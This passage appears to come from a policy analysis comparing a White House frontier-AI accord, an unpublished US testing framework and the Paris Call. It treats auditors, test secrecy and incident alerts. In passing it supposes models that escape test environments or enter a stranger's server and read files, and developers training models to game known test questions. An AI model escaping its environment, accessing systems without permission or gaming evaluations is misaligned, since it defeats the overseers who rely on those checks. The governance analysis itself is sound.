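Schellman would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms, and small research groups that are good at testing models might find such rules expensive to meet. But the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Financial auditors have worked under independence rules for decades because the companies they examine pay them, and AI developers will pay their auditors too.

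Expertise is harder to arrange than independence, because people who understand how a model might behave under attack seldom know how to examine a company's controls and records. Desai wants both kinds of expert involved. As an example of how they might combine, she gives a joint offering from the American accountants' body AICPA and the startup AIUC, which pairs an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. That should suit a company selling a fairly stable product. But a frontier developer can finish training a much more capable model between two quarterly tests, so its auditor would need to test each new model as well.

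### A framework for six companies

Unlike NIST's AI framework, the accord leaves little doubt about who has to act, because it has six named signatories. If Meta has no auditor on 1 January, for example, Meta will clearly be responsible.

A short list of readers also makes a framework faster. NIST needed 18 months to get from its first request for information to version 1.0. The White House and the six companies went from signatures to deadlines in a little over nine weeks. (The comparison flatters the accord, which is a page of promises, while NIST had to write and revise a long document.)

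The ACLU could comment on NIST's drafts, but the accord was made so quickly that the group had no similar chance to ask why it omits discrimination. The companies that would have to do the work took part in the discussions, but people with an interest in the answer did not.

Developers outside the group are the larger problem for catastrophic risk. Microsoft and Amazon have their own frameworks for severe risks but didn't sign, and neither did any Chinese developer. Extra care by six companies achieves little if a seventh is reckless with an equally capable model. A fixed list also becomes outdated when a new company reaches the frontier. The accord could have been open to any developer above a certain level of capability or computing power, which would have kept responsibilities clear while allowing new members.

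The accord gives the developer of the frontier model behind the hiring tool four layers to build, but it assigns no tasks to companies further down the chain, such as the vendor and the employer. That is reasonable for a pledge about escaped models and weapons. It would be a poor template for guidance on everyday harms, which often arise from decisions that only the vendor or the employer can make.

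### The federal testing framework that the public can't read

In August 2026 the US government finalised a framework for testing frontier models. The government has not published it, and a lawsuit seeks its release. Outsiders therefore can't be sure which dangers the tests cover, what result counts as a failure, or what happens to a model that fails.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to answer them, and the scores would then be a poor measure of the model's real abilities. Detailed tests for weapons knowledge might also help someone build a weapon.

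These reasons apply much more to the test questions than to the framework. The government could publish the list of dangers, the people responsible for each test and the level at which a result becomes unacceptable, but withhold the questions, just as examination boards publish a syllabus and keep the exam paper secret. Some thresholds might occasionally reveal something sensitive, such as how much help with a weapon the government thinks a model can already give, but officials could redact those thresholds.

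The usefulness of an unpublished framework depends on who has a copy. A government tester with a copy can follow it. Developers who receive it in confidence can prepare for the tests and fix faults before release. A smaller developer without a copy can't use it to improve its own tests, even if it wants to. A hospital told that a model has passed can't tell whether the tests covered false medical statements or only cyber attacks.

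Outsiders can't correct mistakes in the unpublished testing framework. Public comments led NIST to add misuse to its description of security, but if the testing framework has a similar gap, only the few people with access can notice it. Publication through the lawsuit could let others find such gaps, though a heavily redacted copy might contain little more than the section headings.

Secrecy also removes most of what makes guidance voluntary in a useful sense. An organisation can choose to follow, adapt or ignore NIST's AI framework, but it can't make that choice about a document it isn't allowed to read.

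### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026).

| | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Six companies and President Trump | Six countries and ten companies |
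| Notable absences | Microsoft, Amazon, all Chinese developers | The US, China, Google, Meta |
| Outside checks | An auditor or evaluator for each company | Outside testing "where appropriate" |
| Incidents | The company fixes the problem, under its board's supervision | Signatories share alerts about serious incidents |
| Deadlines | None at first, then five commitments due by the end of January 2027 | None |
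| Common limit on risk | None | None |

OpenAI and Anthropic signed both, so they have promised to hire an auditor and to warn others about serious incidents. Google and Meta have promised only to hire an auditor, and Microsoft only to warn others.

"Where appropriate" lets a company decide when an outsider should test its models, so a careless company can skip testing without breaking its pledge. The accord is stricter on this point because it requires every signatory to have an auditor.

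The shared alerts improve on the accord. If one developer finds that a model can escape a common type of test environment, the others can check their own environments before the same thing happens to them. That warning would not reach competitors through any of the accord's four layers.

The alerts will work less well if signatories disagree about which incidents are serious. Suppose that models at two companies each enter a stranger's server and read a few files, and nobody loses any money. One company sends an alert because it considers any unauthorised entry serious, while the other sends nothing because it counts only actual damage. The company that reported looks more dangerous than its competitor, and may be slower to report next time. A shared definition, such as one that treats any entry without the owner's permission as serious, would remove much of that disincentive.

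A common limit on risk would instead settle what happens after a test. Suppose an outside tester finds, as in the earlier invented example, that 13 of 20 novices succeeded with a model's help. Under the Paris Call, one company could hold the model back and another could release a similar model the next day, without either breaking a promise. With an agreed limit of, say, 10 in 20, both would have to hold their models back.

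Leaving such a number out in November was defensible, because six countries and ten companies would have found it hard to agree on one, and some might have refused to sign. The signatories could still have set a date for agreeing on one, as the White House and its six companies later did for their auditors.
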